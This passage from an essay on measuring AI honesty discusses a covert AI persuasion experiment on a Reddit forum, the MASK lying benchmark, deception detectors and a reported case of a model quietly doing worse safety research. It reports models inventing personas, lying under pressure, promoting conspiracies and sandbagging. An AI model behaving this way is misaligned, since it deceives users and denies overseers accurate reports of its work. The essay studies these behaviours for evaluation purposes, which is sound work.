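The comparison favours the machines. For each post, the software wrote 16 replies and a model judge picked one in a knockout tournament, while ordinary users had no such help. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a normal curve and the judge's ranking has a correlation of only 0.3 with it, the winner will be about half a standard deviation more persuasive than an average draft. The analysis also left out more than half of the posts because their authors or others had later deleted them.

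The researchers report that no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This fits Zhu and Molnar's results, but it is weak evidence that users believed people wrote them, because a user who suspected a machine could have moved on without saying so.

The accounts also claimed to be particular kinds of people. Jaidka and Ahmed (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% adopted an identity and 65% claimed authority from personal experience. Moderators' examples include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

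The comments contained falsehoods, but they are poor evidence of what the models would have done by themselves. The researchers' summary mentions no instruction to invent these people, but iAfrica reports that the prompts suggested disregarding ethical concerns and falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A model judge then chose the drafts, and a researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted.

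Critics objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Others feared that members would stop trusting one another. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. But they could have studied persuasion without experimenting on unsuspecting users. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

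The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible. The researchers apologised and, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports, decided not to publish the results.

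Covert persuasion doesn't always work so well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' attitudes by 0.36. The people in the covert group knew they were talking to a machine but did not know it was trying to persuade them. The Reddit users, by contrast, had asked for counterarguments, which probably made them easier to persuade than most people.

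### Comparing statements with beliefs

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests whether a model is honest by comparing its statements with the answers it gives when it has no reason to lie. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples is about a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

The model first responds to a prompt that gives it an incentive to state something false, for example in a press statement. Researchers then ask it about the same fact in a neutral way, three times, to find out what it believes. They ask two further indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A model judge works out what each response commits the model to, and a program compares the results. If S is the statement under pressure, B the belief and T the truth, then

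- the model lies if S ≠ B
- the model is inaccurate if B ≠ T

Suppose the true rate was 11.4% but a model believes it was 4%. The model is wrong but honest if it writes 4%, and it counts as lying if it writes 11.4%, even though that statement is true. "Belief" here only means an answer the model gives consistently when asked neutral questions, so the researchers can set aside the dispute about whether models really believe things.

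The results for three models can be set beside their scores in Jones and Bergen's games:

| Model | Win rate, plain prompt | Win rate, persona | Lies on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested | 44.5% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | 28.0% |

GPT-4o did worst in the Turing test but lied as often as GPT-4.5. LLaMa lied much less than either, although it did about as well as GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt. These three models are now old and too few to show a general pattern.

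In a slightly larger comparison, *Lies We Can See* (2026) gave MASK to 12 models that had also played secret impostors in a social game. Models that scored as more honest on MASK won slightly less often as impostors, but the correlation was only −0.16. With 12 models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.67 and 0.45.

MASK also has weaknesses. Some of its prompts ask for text that would mislead a third party, so a lie may partly reflect obedience to the user rather than an inclination to deceive. It also checks only one chosen fact for a contradiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same response, so MASK undercounts deception. The undercount matters less for comparing models than for labelling individual answers.

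Ren and colleagues also deliberately excluded deception by omission, which later benchmarks cover more fully. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes one of these, Liar's Bench, whose six scenarios include leaving out important information and evading a question with irrelevant truths.

Evasion is particularly hard to judge from the reply alone. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automatic detector called Jev on another set of deceptive answers, DeceptionBench. Jev's score was the chance that it rates a random deceptive answer as more deceptive than a random honest one. The score rose from 0.926 to 0.976 when Jev was given the model's deceptive goal. Adding the correct answer then raised it by only 0.003. Without the goal, an evasive reply could look like an ordinary one.

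Researchers can also compare a model's statements with its actions. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A reader who saw only the model's account of its work would have been unlikely to notice.

### Why seeming sincere is a poor check

In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the same words made a sender seem much better or worse depending on where readers believed the words came from. How sincere a message seems therefore depends partly on the reader's assumptions, and readers can't tell from the text when those assumptions are wrong.

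People can also put more trust in a model that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. Their ratings were a misleading guide to the model's deceptiveness, and its instructions and behaviour were a better one. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

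A simple calculation shows how little an impression may add even when it points the right way. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are lies, and readers find 80% of its honest answers and 70% of its lies sincere. The chance that a sincere-seeming answer is a lie is then

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

The reader initially saw a 20% chance that the model was lying and has learned almost nothing about whether it is. If developers then train the model to seem sincere, its lies may become more convincing along with its honest answers.

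### What to report instead

Evaluators should describe a Turing-test result as a measure of a model's ability to pass as human with a particular prompt, and report it separately from any measure of honesty. They should also record how often the model refused to pose as human. Jones and Bergen have published their transcripts, so researchers could already count how often each model answered falsely when a judge asked whether it was human.

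To measure a model's inclination to deceive, researchers would have to test it without instructing it to deceive. They could give it a human character without telling it to hide that it is an AI, then have people sincerely ask whether they are talking to a person. Comparing its answers with those it gives when explicitly told to pass as human would show how much of the deception came from the instruction. The test would also need many conversations, because even a model that gave no false answers in 100 of them could still give them at a rate as high as about 3%.

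For other kinds of honesty, evaluators should report lies, honest answers and evasions separately. MASK's honesty score gives a model credit for any response that isn't a lie, including an evasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, the lowest rate among the ten models in the published table. But no model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude neither lied nor was openly honest in at least a quarter of them.
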